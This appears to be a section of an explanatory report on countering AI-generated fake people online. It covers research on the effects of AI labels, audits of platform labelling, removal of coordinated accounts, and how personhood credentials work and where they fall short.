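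A more innocent explanation is that participants were answering questions about a story, in which the official and the influencer were characters and the video was almost the only information about them. Someone asked whether a film's villain is guilty would likewise answer within the story rather than point out that it is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. These experiments may exaggerate how much influence survives a label, because a shopper can ignore a labelled customer and read about the product elsewhere. They may also understate it, because Spearing and colleagues showed their warning by itself for at least five seconds, while viewers on TikTok have to notice a label beside a moving face.

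A label's wording also affects how well it works. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans real social-media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label they tried reduced belief in the posts. In the first of their two experiments, "AI-Generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27, both fairly small effects. Labels that only mentioned AI did little to stop people from saying they would share or like a post.

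An "AI-generated" label is especially ambiguous on a testimonial. A viewer might think that a real customer used AI to tidy up her video, or that a real patient's face was replaced to protect her privacy. "This customer does not exist" would be clearer, but few sellers would use that label voluntarily.

### When only some posts have labels

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled posts. If a platform labels some false stories, readers may assume that it has checked the others. Psychologists call this the *implied truth effect*. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

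Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, looked for a similar effect with AI labels. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge claims in posts illustrated with either AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw accurate labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

Participants who saw labels were slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images. They correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But they also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

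The participants seem to have taken "AI-generated" to mean "false". That assumption would protect them fairly well from an invented customer, whose experience is always false, but not from "William", the YouTube commentator whose face needs no label because it belongs to a hired actor.

Something similar happens with descriptions of people. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* also summarises an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Telling readers that an AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. Social-media feeds are such a mixture, so a label would probably reduce trust in an invented person there by some amount. But a seller who breaks a labelling rule may gain trust because his competitors obey it.

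### Platform rules and how often they work

TikTok requires a visible label on AI-generated pictures, video and audio of realistic people or scenes, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube also make users disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead viewers. These rules apply whether or not the person shown is real. Since 1 June 2026, Meta has also scanned advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and labelled AI content automatically.

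X has a narrower rule on AI content but an unusually direct one on invented people.

| Platform | Undisclosed AI content | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Realistic people and scenes need a visible label | Bans covert influence operations and spam |
| Meta | Realistic content that could mislead needs disclosure; automatic labels on advertisements | Bans networks of accounts that hide who runs them |
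| YouTube | Realistic content that could mislead needs disclosure | Bans spam and acts against mass-produced "inauthentic content" |
| X | Bans deceptive AI media that is likely to cause harm | Bans posing as someone who doesn't exist in order to mislead |

TikTok's systems have labelled more than three billion videos, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many went unlabelled. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested labelling by posting 516 AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. TikTok had labelled only videos from its own AI tool.

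In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Neither audit included X.

Some of the failures involved metadata. A label appears only if the AI company attaches metadata and the platform reads it. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

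Indicator's test was easy because it used well-known tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. An operator who generates a face with a downloaded model can leave no record for a platform to read. The audits leave out creators who label their own work, but someone who invents a customer is unlikely to do that. Suppose a label halves an invented witness's influence and a platform labels a third of such videos. Labelling would then reduce their total influence by only a sixth, even if the implied truth effect did not make the unlabelled videos more persuasive.

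### Deleting accounts without examining faces

A platform can also act against an operator without determining whether the faces he uses are fake, by checking whether accounts that claim to be independent are under the same control. If 300 accounts presented as women from different states log in from one office, or were registered with the same payment card, the platform has good evidence of deception even if every photograph is genuine.

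This approach covers cases that no labelling rule could. YouTube closed 20 channels like William's for spam, although their hosts had real faces. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a large number of fake accounts that only repost what real people have written. AI might choose the posts, but there would be no AI-generated content to label.

A fair rule has to punish hidden control rather than coordination, because real volunteers who post a campaign's slogan at the same hour are not deceiving anyone about who they are. Looking for coordination is also little use against a single invented doctor who isn't coordinating with anyone.

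Deleting an account ends its reach, but platforms often act only after an outsider reports it. TikTok removed nearly 200 accounts in October 2025 after Indicator contacted it. In February 2026 YouTube banned six channels and stopped four others from earning money after Indicator reported on them. X and YouTube had also removed the stolen-photograph accounts and the "ghost creators" only after journalists exposed them. These cases may make the platforms look worse than they are, because networks that platforms delete quickly seldom become news.

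Operators can also replace the accounts that platforms remove. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. The range is too wide to establish the size of the trade, but even the lower figure means that many people were buying replacements.

### How proof of personhood works

An operator could not keep coming back if each account required something that a person can get only once. Adler and colleagues propose a *personhood credential*, a digital certificate that its holder is a human being who has not already received one from the same issuer. The idea builds on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s. Here is how one version could work for a woman who wants to join an online forum:

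1. She goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows evidence that she is a real person, perhaps a passport. The issuer checks that it has not given her a credential before.
2. Her phone generates a long random number, *s*, and keeps it secret. The issuer signs a credential that contains *s* in a disguised form, so it never learns the number.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a calculation that convinces the forum that she holds a validly signed credential without revealing which one, much as she could prove that she knows the combination of a safe by opening it.
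4. Her phone also calculates a pseudonym, *p* = *H*(*s*, forum's name). *H* is a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The proof confirms that the phone used the *s* in her credential.
5. The forum checks how many accounts *p* already has, and refuses to open another if she has reached the limit.

If she tries to join again, her phone produces the same *p*, so the forum recognises her without knowing who she is. On a dating site, her phone produces a different *p* because the site name is different. The issuer knows that she has a credential but not where she uses it, and the forum knows only *p*. Even if they compared records, they could not use the credential to match her name to her account.

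The limit could be more than one account per person. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one, and a person could therefore hold several credentials. Suppose someone wanted to run 304 accounts, the number that featured the pro-Trump avatars on TikTok.

| Issuers the site accepts | Accounts allowed per credential | Accounts per person | People needed for 304 accounts |
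|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 304 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 102 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 61 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 21 |

Even under the loosest of these limits, a lone operator would need to find 20 accomplices. Banning an account would also hurt him more, because he could not replace it once he had opened as many accounts as his credentials allowed.

A personhood credential shows that a human opened an account, but not that she is a doctor, has tried the supplement she recommends, or writes her own messages. Adler and colleagues concede that someone could verify a dating profile and then hand it over to an AI. Romance-fraud syndicates could do this more easily than most, because they already hold thousands of people in their compounds and could force each of them to enrol.

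A "verified human" badge could even help a lone impostor. Three of the invented doctors that Maldita.es found on Instagram had Meta's blue badge, and viewers may think a badge proves more than it does. A platform could reduce this risk by enforcing the limit without displaying a badge.

### Deployments so far

The best-known proof-of-personhood system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Users prove they are human by visiting an Orb, a device that scans their irises. By October 2026, people in more than 150 countries could download World's app, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, but they still had to find an Orb to prove they were human.

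World is expanding into other kinds of verification. Its foundation raised $52.5 million in July (PYMNTS, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, 2026). In September, World released free software for making zero-knowledge proofs on a phone, which McConvey's *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (2026) describes as useful for age checks too. Its October launch combined credentials with tests that a live person is in front of the camera (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

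Credentials need not involve biometrics. Adler and colleagues mention a Person Credential in British Columbia and the EU's planned digital identity wallets, and suggest that a state could give a credential to anyone with a tax number.

These projects are evidence that the technology can work, but not that it reduces deception. A platform could test whether it does by requiring credentials in randomly chosen communities and comparing how many fake networks later turned up there and elsewhere.

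### Objections and replies

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees may find it particularly hard to get or keep a proof-of-personhood credential. The researchers say that issuers could accept other evidence and that sites could make credentials optional. Making them optional helps only up to a point, because if most people verify their accounts, readers may start to dismiss anyone who hasn't, including refugees.

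Privacy is a harder problem for people who fear their government. In principle, a credential lets a dissident prove she is a real person without sending a platform her passport. But the government could refuse to issue her the credential. A site could also identify her by other means, such as her browser, or trick her into uploading her passport to "renew" the credential. Even if the cryptography is sound, she may stay silent because she doesn't trust it. Still, many platforms would otherwise ask for a photograph of her passport, which would be worse for her.

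In 2024 Adler and colleagues based their proof-of-personhood proposal on AI's inability to appear in person or break the best cryptography. The assumption about cryptography looks less safe as AI improves at mathematics, so issuers would need to be able to replace a broken scheme quickly.

Issuers would also have a lot of power. One that controlled access to every large platform could shut people out of public life, and a dishonest one could make credentials for people who do not exist. A government that runs a troll farm could give its staff 10,000 of these fake credentials. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, published software and a choice of issuers. Sites could also reject credentials from a government they distrust, but that would exclude its ordinary citizens along with its trolls.

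People can also sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and then hand them over to bots. Virelox already offered performers $26 a video to play invented commentators, and lending a credential would be less work. If each person could have only one account and people rented out their credentials for $20 each, an operator would pay $6,080 for 304 accounts, less than the $11,000 or more that videos for the pro-Trump avatars might have cost.

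Issuers can make renting credentials less attractive by having them expire or requiring holders to confirm regularly that they still have them. Lenders also risk losing their own access to a site if it bans the account. But the site cannot identify the lender, because the anonymity that protects dissidents also covers people who lend their credentials.
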